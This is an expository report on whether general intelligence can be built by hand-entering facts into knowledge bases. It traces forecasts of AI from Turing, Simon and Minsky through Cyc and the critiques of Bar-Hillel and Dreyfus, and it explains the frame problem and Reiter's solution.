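# Can General Intelligence Be Built by Adding Facts? Knowledge Bases and the Forecast of AI in Ten to Twenty Years

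## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Since the 1950s, some artificial intelligence researchers have held that a machine would become generally intelligent if people gave it enough facts about the world and ordinary logical methods for drawing conclusions from them. Many have also forecast that such a machine was ten to twenty years away. Either claim could be right while the other is wrong.

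The claim that general intelligence can be built by adding facts starts from the familiar observation that people who know more usually cope better. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) describe an engineer facing a faulty circuit of a kind she has never seen. She can fall back on her general knowledge of electronics, on her experience with the same manufacturer's other products and, failing that, on turning the circuit off and on or hitting it.

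They also had numbers from Dendral, a program that Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues built at Stanford to work out which molecular structures could fit a given chemical formula. For one formula, geometry alone left 42,867,912 candidates. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut that to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for mass spectra and some basic chemistry cut it to 1,074,648, and rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data left a single structure. The program's builders picked this one example, from a field where chemists already had good rules. It shows that knowledge can greatly reduce the search in a narrow task, but it isn't evidence about general intelligence.

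The other reason for believing the claim is that programs fail when they lack facts any child knows. An expert system is a program that gives advice in one specialist field by applying rules its builders drew from experts. Lenat and Feigenbaum suggest that a skin-disease program of this sort, given the details of an old car with patches of red rust, might diagnose measles. Lenat's talk *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, from the same period, makes the same point with Mycin, a real program for diagnosing meningitis. Given a broken bicycle, Mycin will report which kind of meningitis the bicycle has. Both are teaching examples, not records of trials. Researchers use the term "brittleness" for a program's tendency to fail absurdly just outside the cases it was built for.

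Three statements would be enough to block the measles diagnosis: a car is an inanimate object, measles is a disease, and inanimate objects do not get diseases. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on Lenat's Cyc project, includes the last among its sample statements. Medical textbooks leave out such statements because they are commonsense knowledge, meaning what nearly everyone knows and so rarely writes down. *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (Stanford Magazine, 2002) gives the example that if George Bush is in Washington, so is his foot, which a computer has to be told. Loading an encyclopedia into the machine would therefore not help much, because its writers left out what they expected every reader to know.

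### Facts, rules and the program that combines them

A knowledge base stores statements about the world in a form that a program can search and use for reasoning. Each statement is an assertion, which can be a fact about a particular thing or a general rule about many things. An inference engine is the program that derives new statements from those already in the knowledge base.

In an invented example, a photo library holds a picture captioned "Tom watches his daughter Anna take her first steps", and somebody searches for a person smiling. No word in the caption matches the request. A person reading the caption would still pick the picture, and a small knowledge base can reach the same answer. The first three assertions are facts from the caption. The other five are rules already in the knowledge base, with X and Y standing for any two people.

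1. Anna is Tom's daughter.
2. Anna is taking her first steps.
3. Tom is watching Anna.
4. If Y is X's daughter, then Y is X's child.
5. If Y is X's child, then X usually loves Y.
6. If Y is taking her first steps, then Y is achieving something.
7. If X loves Y, and Y is achieving something, and X is watching Y, then X usually feels proud.
8. If X feels proud, then X is usually smiling.

The inference engine replaces X with Tom and Y with Anna, and adds a line whenever it finds every condition of a rule in the store.

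9. Anna is Tom's child (from 1 and 4).
10. Tom probably loves Anna (from 9 and 5).
11. Anna is achieving something (from 2 and 6).
12. Tom probably feels proud (from 10, 11, 3 and 7).
13. Tom is probably smiling (from 12 and 8).

The engine can also work backward. It starts from the question "who is smiling?", finds in rule 8 that a proud person usually is, and looks for someone proud, which leads it back to the caption. Programmers call the first direction forward chaining and the second backward chaining. Mycin used backward chaining, and Lenat and Feigenbaum took the success of programs with such simple engines as a sign that the programs' power came from their knowledge bases.

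*Beating Common Sense into Interactive Applications*, by Lieberman, Liu and colleagues, describes a similar real case from a demonstration of Cyc, the large hand-written knowledge base that Lenat's team began in 1984. A user asked for a picture of someone disappointed and got one of the runner who finished second in the Boston Marathon. The match relied on the facts that a marathon is a contest, that the goal of a contest is to come first, and that people who do not reach their goals are disappointed. The paper calls this great when it works, but reports that coverage was still sparse and inference still unreliable.

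The small example already shows some of the problems. Without rule 6, the engine cannot conclude anything about Tom's mood, because no other line connects walking with achievement. The word "usually" also allows exceptions, so the conclusion may be wrong if, for example, Tom has toothache. If each of the three rules containing "usually" holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain holds about 73 times in a hundred (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). A chain with ten such rules holds about 35 times in a hundred. Adding more rules of this kind does not make a long chain more reliable, though a more direct rule might replace it.

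An advantage of the method is that rules can be reused. Rules 7 and 8 don't mention walking, so with one more assertion, that graduating is an achievement, they also cover a mother at a graduation ceremony. Each new assertion can combine with all the old ones, so people who believed in the method expected additions to become more useful as the knowledge base grew.

### Enough facts, or enough to start learning

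Two different claims go under the idea that facts make a machine intelligent.

The sufficiency claim is that enough facts plus known methods of inference amount to general intelligence. Lenat and Feigenbaum stated it plainly as the "Knowledge Is All There Is" hypothesis. It holds that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated control structure (the part of a program that selects the next step) that researchers have yet to discover. They argued that researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough for knowledge to be the bottleneck, and that a strategy for choosing the next step is itself knowledge, which people can enter like any other. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, took the opposite view in Stanford Magazine, arguing that the field needed machines that were better at reasoning and manipulating facts rather than machines with more facts.

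A program that has every relevant fact and still fails would count against the sufficiency claim. For example, an engine might have the eight assertions about Tom and Anna in a store with ten million others, and try irrelevant combinations for a week without reaching line 13. Nothing is missing from the store, so the fault lies in the reasoning. A defender could reply that one fact was missing, namely a rule about which assertions to try first. If that reply is always allowed, no failure can count against the claim. A fair test has to fix the list of needed assertions beforehand, including search rules, and then check whether the program handles new cases without further additions.

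The threshold claim is that once people have entered enough facts by hand, a machine can learn the rest by reading and experiment. Lenat and Feigenbaum set out three stages. First, people write a large knowledge base by hand. The program then adds to it faster by reading. Once it has reached the edge of what humanity knows, it learns more by making its own discoveries.

On this view, people must enter facts by hand before a program can learn by reading, because reading itself requires knowledge. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives two sentences: the police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence, and the police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence. "They" means the police in the first and the demonstrators in the second. The grammar is the same, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell which is meant. A program without that knowledge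 will misread the sentence and store a falsehood, which may then cause it to misread later sentences.

The breakeven point is the size at which a knowledge base gains more facts per hour of human work from reading than from hand entry. Suppose a person can add ten assertions an hour by hand. The knowledge base is past breakeven if an hour spent correcting what the program has drawn from text adds twenty sound assertions, but not if it adds only six. A knowledge base that grew to the promised size while reading still added fewer assertions per hour than hand entry would count against the threshold claim. Here too, somebody has to name the size in advance, or the threshold can always be raised. Lenat wrote that about a million hand-made axioms, his word for assertions, would be a critical mass from which further collection by reading and learning could begin in the mid-1990s.

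Either claim could be false while the other is true. Facts might be sufficient for intelligence but never become easy to collect, and a machine might read well and store a vast number of facts but remain poor at planning or invention. If a machine reached general intelligence without a hand-written knowledge base, that would refute a third claim, that no other route exists, but neither of these two. Lenat came close to holding the third claim as well. He wrote that he took up hand entry reluctantly, after concluding that the other approaches to language and learning would probably never scale up.

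The main alternative to entering facts by hand is learning from data. A person who enters a fact writes a line such as "proud people usually smile", which anyone can later read, correct or delete. In learning from data, a program instead receives many examples, such as labelled photographs or sentences with a missing word. It makes a guess at each and slightly changes its internal numbers whenever the guess is wrong. After enough examples its guesses may fit the habits of proud people quite well, though no single number in it stands for the rule. Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, work this way. Learning requires data and computing rather than the skilled labour of hand entry, and its results are harder to inspect. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) makes a stronger case against learning, claiming that it finds correlation and not causation,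 needs a large volume of data and cannot explain its results, though Cycorp sells the hand-written alternative. The reading in the threshold claim is also a kind of learning, but it produces more assertions, in the same legible form as those that people typed in.

### General intelligence and the scoring of forecasts

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the range of intellectual work people do. Forecasters' definitions may differ in important ways, such as whether the machine must match an average adult or the best specialist, and whether skilled manual work counts. Lenat and Feigenbaum listed perceptual and motor tasks among those to which their principles might not apply. They proposed only that the machine should know enough about seeing and moving to understand people who do them. Not everyone who collected facts was aiming at AGI. In the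 talk, Lenat described his goal as "mental amplification", a tool that lets people think better, much as a car lets them travel faster.

The forecast horizon is the number of years between the date of a forecast and the date by which the event is predicted to happen. Suppose a researcher wrote in January 2005 that there was a 70 per cent chance that by January 2020 a machine would do any office job as well as the average person who holds it. The horizon is fifteen years. No such machine existed in January 2020, so the forecast missed. If one appears in 2030, the forecast will still be a miss, and it will have been at least ten years too early.

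Because this researcher gave a probability, the forecast's error can be measured. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers "fifty-fifty" gets 0.25 each time. This forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. It would have scored (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the machine had arrived in time. A single bad score proves little about the forecaster, since events with a 70 per cent chance should fail to happen three times in ten, and distinguishing poor judgement from bad luck requires a series of forecasts.

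Most forecasts about AGI are less precise than this. Many give a year but no probability, so they can only be judged right or wrong. A forecast of "in ten to twenty years" can be judged wrong only after twenty years have passed without the event. "Machines will soon think" can't be scored at all because it gives no deadline. A researcher who says "fifteen years" in 1970 and again in 1990 has made two forecasts, one for 1985 and one for 2005, and each has to be judged separately.

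A forecast's date can also be right even if the theory behind it is wrong. Someone might predict AGI by a certain year because they expect a knowledge base to be large enough by then, and AGI might arrive by that year through a different method.

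## 1950 to 1973: the first forecasts and the first counts of facts

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the earliest of the famous forecasts in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He described an imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then must say which is which. Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" a computer storing about a thousand million binary digits would play so well that the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) restates this as a 30 per cent pass rate by 2000.

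No program reached that rate by 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators in five-minute games took GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, for the human 73 per cent of the time. The forecast came true at most about 25 years late. It was much narrower than a forecast of AGI, because a machine can pass for a person in a short chat without being able to do that person's job.

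Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He also estimated that at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to fill the machine's store, provided they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method and suggested building a simple machine, like a child's mind, and teaching it, so his forecast didn't depend on people typing in everything the machine would need to know.

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 funding proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. In the opening, reprinted in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, they asked for a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They forecast "a significant advance" in one or more of these problems if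 a carefully chosen group worked together for a summer.

The Dartmouth proposal promised only "significant" progress on at least one of several problems, and it didn't define "significant". This is much less than Armstrong (2012) described in *How We're Predicting AI*, where he told his audience that the Dartmouth group was basically predicting AGI, or something near it, within months. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a program that proved theorems in logic, but they had largely written it before the meeting. Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal wildly inaccurate, though they also think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time.

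### Deadlines of ten and twenty years

Simon and Newell soon set firmer deadlines. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, a 1958 paper based on a talk that Simon gave in November 1957, they forecast four things within ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997, about thirty years after the deadline.
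- A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". In 1996 William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. People had posed the question, however, so EQP supplied only the proof.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Simon and Newell did not say which critics, or how many, so this one is hard to score.
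- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs. This had not happened by 1967.

None of these is a forecast of general intelligence. Deep Blue could search enormous numbers of chess positions and do nothing else. Simon and Newell also made a general claim in the same paper, that machines would "in a visible future" handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. They gave no date, so nobody can show that the claim was wrong.

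In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". This goes further than most definitions of AGI, because "any work" includes physical work such as laying bricks and nursing the sick. The forecast missed by a wide margin. In 1985 the best-known AI programs were expert systems, each confined to one speciality.

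Minsky was less exact. In *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) he wrote that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Machines of that time could not reliably understand a children's story, so this forecast was wrong too, although "few compartments" and "substantially" leave some room for argument.

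The most extreme forecast of the period is one that Minsky denied making. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months it would reach genius level. Minsky said that Darrach had misquoted him. The quotation fits badly with Minsky's 1967 book, which allowed a whole generation, but that does not prove he was misquoted. No such machine existed by 1978, when the eight years ended. Dreyfus (1992), a philosopher and critic of the field, treats the field's failure to achieve predicted results as a sign of deeper trouble.

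### The program that people could tell things

These forecasts gave dates but hardly any method. McCarthy had proposed a method in a talk at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, England, in late 1958. The printed version, *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), describes the "advice taker", a program that would improve when people made statements to it. The user would not need to know how the program worked or what it already contained. McCarthy's ultimate aim was a program that learned from experience as well as people do, but he argued that a program can't learn something unless it can also be told it, so he wanted to build a program that could be told things first.

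He also gave a definition. A program has common sense if it automatically deduces a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences from what people tell it and what it already knows. In his example, a man sits at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. In plain English, the program has roughly these statements:

1. I am at my desk. The desk and the car are at home. Home and the airport are in the county.
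2. If one thing is at a second, and the second is at a third, then the first is at the third.
3. People can walk around the home and drive around the county.
4. If I am at one of two places inside an area where people can walk, I can walk to the other.
5. If I am at the car, and the car is at one of two places inside an area where people can drive, I can drive to the other.
6. Once I have gone to a place, I am at that place.
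7. I want to be at the airport.
8. If one action makes a second possible, and the second brings about something I want, I should do the first.

The desk and the car are both at home, so I can walk from one to the other (1, 3 and 4). That puts me at the car (6). The car is at home, and both home and the airport are in the county, so I can then drive to the airport (1, 2, 3 and 5). That puts me where I want to be (6 and 7), so I should start by walking to the car (8). McCarthy's program would derive this conclusion as a command, written *do(go(desk,car,walking))*, and carry it out.

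To make the same program plan a trip to the library, someone would only have to add that the library is in the county and that I want to be there, without rewriting the program. Statement 8 is advice about planning, which McCarthy put in the store alongside the facts about desks and cars. Earlier theorem-proving programs had such advice built into their code. Lenat and Feigenbaum later treated search strategies as McCarthy had treated this advice.

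The logician Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, told the meeting that McCarthy's talk belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". Some of his complaints were about facts missing from McCarthy's example, such as the time of departure, the speed of the car, and the possibility that a taxi might be cheaper or that the man might cancel his flight. McCarthy accepted that the example was too simple for practical use, but said he had meant it only as a way of thinking about the reasoning involved. He said the conceptual difficulties already arose at this small scale, and he expected that the example would be easy to make more complex once researchers had solved them.

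Bar-Hillel's main objection was harder to answer. He asked how a machine with countless millions of facts in its memory would pick out the few that mattered for getting to the airport. He didn't believe any program could sort all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones for an arbitrary problem. McCarthy had left this question for another paper. If Bar-Hillel was right, adding facts could make the machine worse at finding an answer, because it would have more facts to consider.

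McCarthy also replied that he had left out statements such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport" because people don't store one for every pair of places they know. A county with 100 known places has 4,950 pairs. With a general rule about driving, the program needs only 100 statements, each saying that one of the places is in the county. The number of facts a machine needs therefore depends heavily on how much it can infer.

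McCarthy never completed the advice taker, but others tried the method on small problems. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, describes a problem in which a blind robot hand has to carry a red object from "here" to "there". The answer takes four steps: let go of anything held, go here, pick something up, go there. To deduce it by formal logic, a program also needs statements about everything that each action leaves unchanged, for example that letting go of an object doesn't move it. Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, reported that these extra statements made automatic deduction unmanageable even in this toy problem.

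### Minsky's hundred thousand facts

Minsky (1968), in *Semantic Information Processing*, reprinted McCarthy's paper with other early work on programs that used meaning. In his introduction he estimated that about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge would let a machine behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, "if properly organized", would be enough for a very great intelligence. He told readers who found the argument unconvincing to multiply both figures by ten.

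Minsky reached these numbers by surveying his own memory. He left out specialist knowledge and listed kinds of everyday knowledge, such as the properties of space, the uses of a few thousand objects, thousands of facts about tens of people and tens of facts about thousands of people. The list grew quickly at first and then became hard to extend. He had the impression that a person could find fewer than ten areas with more than ten thousand items each, fewer than a hundred with a thousand each, and fewer than a thousand with a hundred each. In each case, multiplying the two numbers gives a hundred thousand items.

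The arithmetic is loose, since someone with ninety areas of five thousand items each would stay within all three limits and already know 450,000 things. The larger problem is that Minsky could count only what came to mind, and a list made from memory probably misses much commonsense knowledge. Someone listing facts about his brother might include the brother's job and birthday, but not that the brother is in only one place at a time.

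Minsky's later estimates were far higher. In one article, he took about a thousand of the most common words, gave each of them links to thousands of other concepts, and arrived at millions of units for language alone. In the section *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning* of a 2005 draft chapter, *Part VI. Common Sense*, he estimated perhaps a million items for each important realm of life. He found it easy to think of a dozen such realms but hard to think of a hundred, so he concluded that a machine that reasoned like a person might need a few dozen million items. That is several hundred times the figure he had given in 1968 for ordinary sensible behaviour.

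Still, the 1968 figure made the job look possible. One person working 2,000 hours a year and entering ten assertions an hour, a rate assumed for illustration, could enter a hundred thousand in five years. Ten people could enter a million in the same time. A million, Minsky's larger figure, is also the critical mass Lenat later gave for learning by reading.

Other researchers doubted that the total would be so small. Terry Winograd, who wrote a program at MIT that conversed in English about toy blocks, had used a pair of sentences much like Lenat's example of the police and the demonstrators. Michie concluded that the knowledge needed to resolve such ambiguities in any text was limited only by what the writers knew.

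It also matters which facts a program uses, not only how many it has. Michie repeated McCarthy's puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. A program that tries arrangements one after another will run out of time, especially on a larger board. But opposite corners have the same colour, and every domino covers one black square and one white. The cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the answer is no. These two facts make the search unnecessary, as long as the program recognises that colour is relevant. Michie wrote that researchers were still looking for ways to represent problems so that programs would use such key facts automatically.

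### What other computer scientists expected

Simon and Minsky were leaders of the field, and their forecasts became famous partly because they were bold. Michie's article also reports a 1972 poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found in the archives that Michie had given the same questionnaire to a small meeting on the social effects of AI, held at Lake Como in June 1972.

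Michie printed the answers as a graph without giving the numbers. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, read these values from it:

| Years until adult human level | Answers | Year implied |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1977 |
| 10 | 1 | 1982 |
| 20 | 17 | 1992 |
| 50 | 19 | 2022 |
| More than 50 | 25 | After 2022 |

Müller and Bostrom label the figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, 18 of the 62 (29 per cent) chose twenty years or less, and 25 (40 per cent) chose more than fifty. The median answer was fifty years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, also gives a median of fifty, though she counts 63 respondents. She points out that the questionnaire seems to have offered only five choices, so some people who meant thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty.

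The famous optimists were therefore not typical by 1972. Nobody chose five years, which is about what *Life* had attributed to Minsky. Simon's deadline of 1985 was thirteen years away, and only one person chose ten years. Seventeen chose twenty years, close to what Minsky had written in 1967, so his view had real support from a minority. A long horizon did not mean that people dismissed the subject. About half of those who answered a question on the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

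The poll can't show what researchers believed in 1958 or 1965, when they had seen fewer disappointments, and Michie did not explain how he chose the 67. However, a separate study from the same period is consistent with the poll. For *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked experts when particular AI products would appear, and described machines as "still remote" from the complexity of human thought.

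Michie himself gave no date for human-level intelligence. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and that a poll could only record opinion. Nineteen people gave a more cautious answer of fifty years, or 2022, but no machine that year could do the range of intellectual work an adult does.

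## 1959 to 1991: why critics said facts would not be enough

Minsky's count of a hundred thousand facts rested on two assumptions, that people could write the facts down and that a machine could then use them. Critics doubted both. Some argued that everyday knowledge is endless or does not consist of separate facts. Others argued that a machine with all the right facts would still fail to pick out the ones it needed, or would take far too long to draw conclusions from them.

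### The box in the pen

In the 1950s many machine translation researchers hoped to do without human translators. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the logician who had ridiculed McCarthy's advice taker, worked on translation himself and thought this hope was unrealistic. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based his argument on a short story. Little John was looking for his toy box and finally found it. The box was in the pen, and John was very happy.

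"Pen" can mean a thing to write with or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have different words for the two. Readers choose the playpen without noticing that they have chosen, because they know roughly how big these things are. The argument runs as follows:

1. To translate "the box was in the pen", a translator has to know the rough sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens.
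2. Other sentences depend on other facts, so a special fix for this sentence will fail on the next one. The machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" of what people know.
3. Nobody can supply one, because people know infinitely many facts and nobody has a scheme that would make a machine infer them when a person would.
4. Therefore no machine will translate as well as a qualified person without human help.

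Bar-Hillel defended the word "infinitely" with an example about chairs. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start the field, had suggested that a machine could work out the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring knowledge that isn't in the text. A program that looks for related words nearby might correctly choose the French *plume* for "the pen was in the inkstand", but it would then also choose *plume* for "the inkstand was in the pen", which is wrong.

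Margaret Masterman, who led a language research group in Cambridge, had already answered an earlier version of the argument. She lowered the target from high-quality translation to "reasonably idiomatic" translation (Masterman, 1959). She noted that Bar-Hillel had produced at least three such sentences and could easily produce more, so she proposed to find what they had in common and deal with that.

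General rules are also the best reply to the point about infinity. A single rule, that a room with exactly eight chairs has fewer than any larger number, covers the endless list. For the toy box example, Minsky proposed giving the program enough everyday geometry and physics to infer that a box is unlikely to be inside a fountain pen. Dreyfus thought Minsky's whole approach was mistaken, but in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he agreed that a machine would not have to store an infinite number of facts, since it could derive new ones from a finite stock.

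Without the appeal to infinity, Bar-Hillel's third premise is only that nobody had a good scheme for inference in 1960. That was true, but it doesn't show that nobody could find one. Bar-Hillel also didn't know how often such sentences occur, and he allowed that a whole scientific article might contain none. His practical advice, to keep a human editor in the process, requires only that such sentences occur sometimes.

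The example shows that translation requires knowledge of the world, but people who built knowledge bases agreed. Lenat made the same point with his sentences about the police and the demonstrators, and took it as a reason to start entering the facts.

### Which facts matter

Hubert Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel had chosen an unfortunate example, because it suggests that adding a fact about sizes would solve the problem. In a James Bond film, he suggested, somebody might whisper "the box is in the pen" and mean a writing pen. Knowing the usual sizes of boxes and pens would then not settle which kind of pen was meant. He took another example from the linguist Jerrold Katz and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In a talk on the history of ideas, "He follows Marx" means that he is a follower of Karl Marx, not that he is walking behind Groucho.

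Dreyfus had set out his main argument in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and he developed it in the book:

1. Any fact can matter in some situation, but in any one situation nearly all facts are irrelevant.
2. A program that works from a store of separate facts therefore needs rules for recognising the situation and selecting the facts that matter in it.
3. These rules must refer to features of the situation, and which features count depends on a wider situation. The program needs further rules to recognise that one.
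4. This goes on without end unless some features matter in the same way everywhere, and nobody has found any that do.
5. Therefore a program of this sort cannot select the relevant facts as people do.

For example, to tell whether a conversation is a conspiracy, it helps to notice what people are wearing and doing, but not the number of insects in the room or the shape of the clouds at noon. A person ignores the insects because this is a social occasion. A program would first have to recognise a social occasion, and to do that it would again need a way to select which features to examine.

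Dreyfus's best-known example is betting on horses. A program that has only the horse's age, its past results, its jockey and the competition might do better than the average gambler. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. The philosopher Charles Taylor added a case in which the jockey, Smith, lost his mother yesterday. A gambler who knows Smith and reads about her death sees at once that it matters. A knowledge base might well contain the rule that people often do less than their best after a close relative dies, but nobody would have thought to label it "horse racing". If the program instead collects everything linked to jockeys, men and horses, it will collect irrelevant facts, such as facts about centaurs. If it checks every fact about Smith, it will also have to consider irrelevant ones, such as his second cousin now being a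 dogcatcher in another city.

In response to Minsky's count, Dreyfus asked, as Bar-Hillel had asked McCarthy, how a program would find the few facts it needed, a problem Minsky admitted was hard. He also doubted that everyday knowledge consists of separate facts that can be counted. A mistake or an embarrassing situation does not seem to be an object, or a fact about an object. Even recognising a chair involves the shape of the human body, the custom of having furniture and the fact that people get tired, and each of these makes sense only together with many others. Dreyfus thought that people may never have had to search an enormous list of facts, and that the problem may arise only because computers need information in separate pieces.

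Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, attacked the 1965 report in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of believing that no program could do something because Dreyfus himself could not imagine how one would. The complaint applies to the fourth premise, that nobody had found features with a fixed relevance, because that premise depends on how hard people had looked.

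A stronger reply is that the program doesn't have to be perfect. Murray Shanahan's *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the view that a reasoner with limited time may rely on rough rules and sometimes stop too early, as people do. A gambler who skips the obituaries will lose the bet on Smith, but people will still consider him intelligent. This weakens the demand that a program consider everything. But as Fodor objected, somebody still has to decide when the program should stop looking, and a rule that stops it in the wrong place will make it fail absurdly.

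Children also pose a difficulty for the argument. They start with a few fixed responses, such as smiling back, and come to judge what matters, so the regress must end somewhere. Dreyfus said that giving a machine some initial reflexes and letting it learn might be a way out, but that nobody in AI was trying it and nobody could explain how a child gets from fixed responses to a sense of context. His argument is therefore much weaker against a machine that learns than against one that relies on facts and relevance rules that people have written.

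Armstrong and colleagues later called Dreyfus's work "very prescient". They thought it could have improved AI research if it had been less hostile to researchers. Dreyfus foresaw difficulties that many specialists had missed, but that doesn't prove the difficulties are permanent.

### What an action leaves unchanged

AI researchers found some of the problems themselves. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove by formal logic that a man could talk to a friend by looking up the friend's number and dialling it. The proof failed because they had not stated that the man would still have a telephone after looking up the number, or that the friend would still be at home. They called this difficulty the frame problem.

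The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler case. A red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Under one rule, an object has a new colour after someone paints it, and under another, it has a new position after someone moves it. A program can deduce from these rules that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious repair is to add "frame axioms", which state what each action leaves unchanged. Michie found such statements unmanageable in his robot-hand problem.

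Suppose a household robot has 100 possible actions and must keep track of 1,000 facts that can change. That makes 100,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes 20 facts, 2,000 of these pairs involve a change, and the other 98,000 each need a frame axiom. That is about as many statements as Minsky had allowed for all of ordinary sensible behaviour, and they cover only what stays the same. Each new action that changed 20 facts would add another 980.

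As an argument against relying on stored facts, the frame problem has this form:

1. To plan, a program must know what will be true after each action.
2. In ordinary logic, it can conclude that a fact is still true only if its statements imply this.
3. Most actions leave most facts unchanged, so the number of frame axioms grows roughly as the number of actions times the number of facts.
4. Therefore a knowledge base for everyday life would need more statements about what stays the same than people could write or a program could use.

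The best reply came from Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist in Toronto, whose *The frame problem in the situation calculus* (1991) offered "a simple solution (sometimes)", as its subtitle puts it. People can list the few actions that change a fact and state that there are no others, instead of listing all the actions that leave it alone. For example, if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down. Andrew Haas had suggested part of the idea in 1987, according to *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*.

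Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, explain the remedy with a breakable object. The object is broken after an action if, and only if, at least one of these is true:

- The action was dropping the object, and the object is fragile.
- The action was setting off a bomb, and the object was next to it.
- The object was already broken, and the action was not repairing it.

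Talking on the phone is not dropping, bombing or repairing, so the program can deduce that a phone call leaves a vase as it was. The general form, for any fact F, is:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

Here, s is the situation before the action a, and do(a, s) is the situation after it. P stands for the conditions in which the action makes F true, and N for those in which it makes F false. The formula means that F is true afterwards exactly when either the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

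The robot now needs one such statement for each of its 1,000 facts, and one for each of its 100 actions to specify when the action is possible. It also needs statements that actions with different names are different actions. About 1,100 main statements replace some 98,000 frame axioms. They are also short, because on average only two actions change each fact in this example.

Reiter's method works only "sometimes", as his subtitle puts it, because people must first list every way in which each fact can change. If they forget that moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, the program will wrongly deduce that the colour is the same. Brachman and Levesque add that the basic method cannot handle an action with an uncertain result, such as tossing a coin.

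Fewer statements do not necessarily mean less work for the program either. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits this kind of statement with solving the problem of representation but not that of inference. After each action, a program may still have to establish, one by one, that its facts haven't changed. Many programs avoid this by updating only what an action directly affects. That is fast, but if a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it from a cupboard, its records may still show the spoon in the cupboard.

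By 1991 the logical problem was largely under control, and Shanahan now calls it "more-or-less solved". But Reiter's remedy does not determine which conclusions are worth drawing. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the same statements may imply both that the cup can now go under the teapot and that the shelf is now clear. The first conclusion matters if the robot is making tea, and the second if it is cleaning the cupboard.

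An index doesn't settle this question, because somebody must first decide what to look up. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after somebody has decided that they are relevant. Philosophers often call this wider difficulty the frame problem too. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) considers the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original problem, and it would be a mistake to count Reiter's success as an answer to Dreyfus.

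### A stored rule does not apply itself

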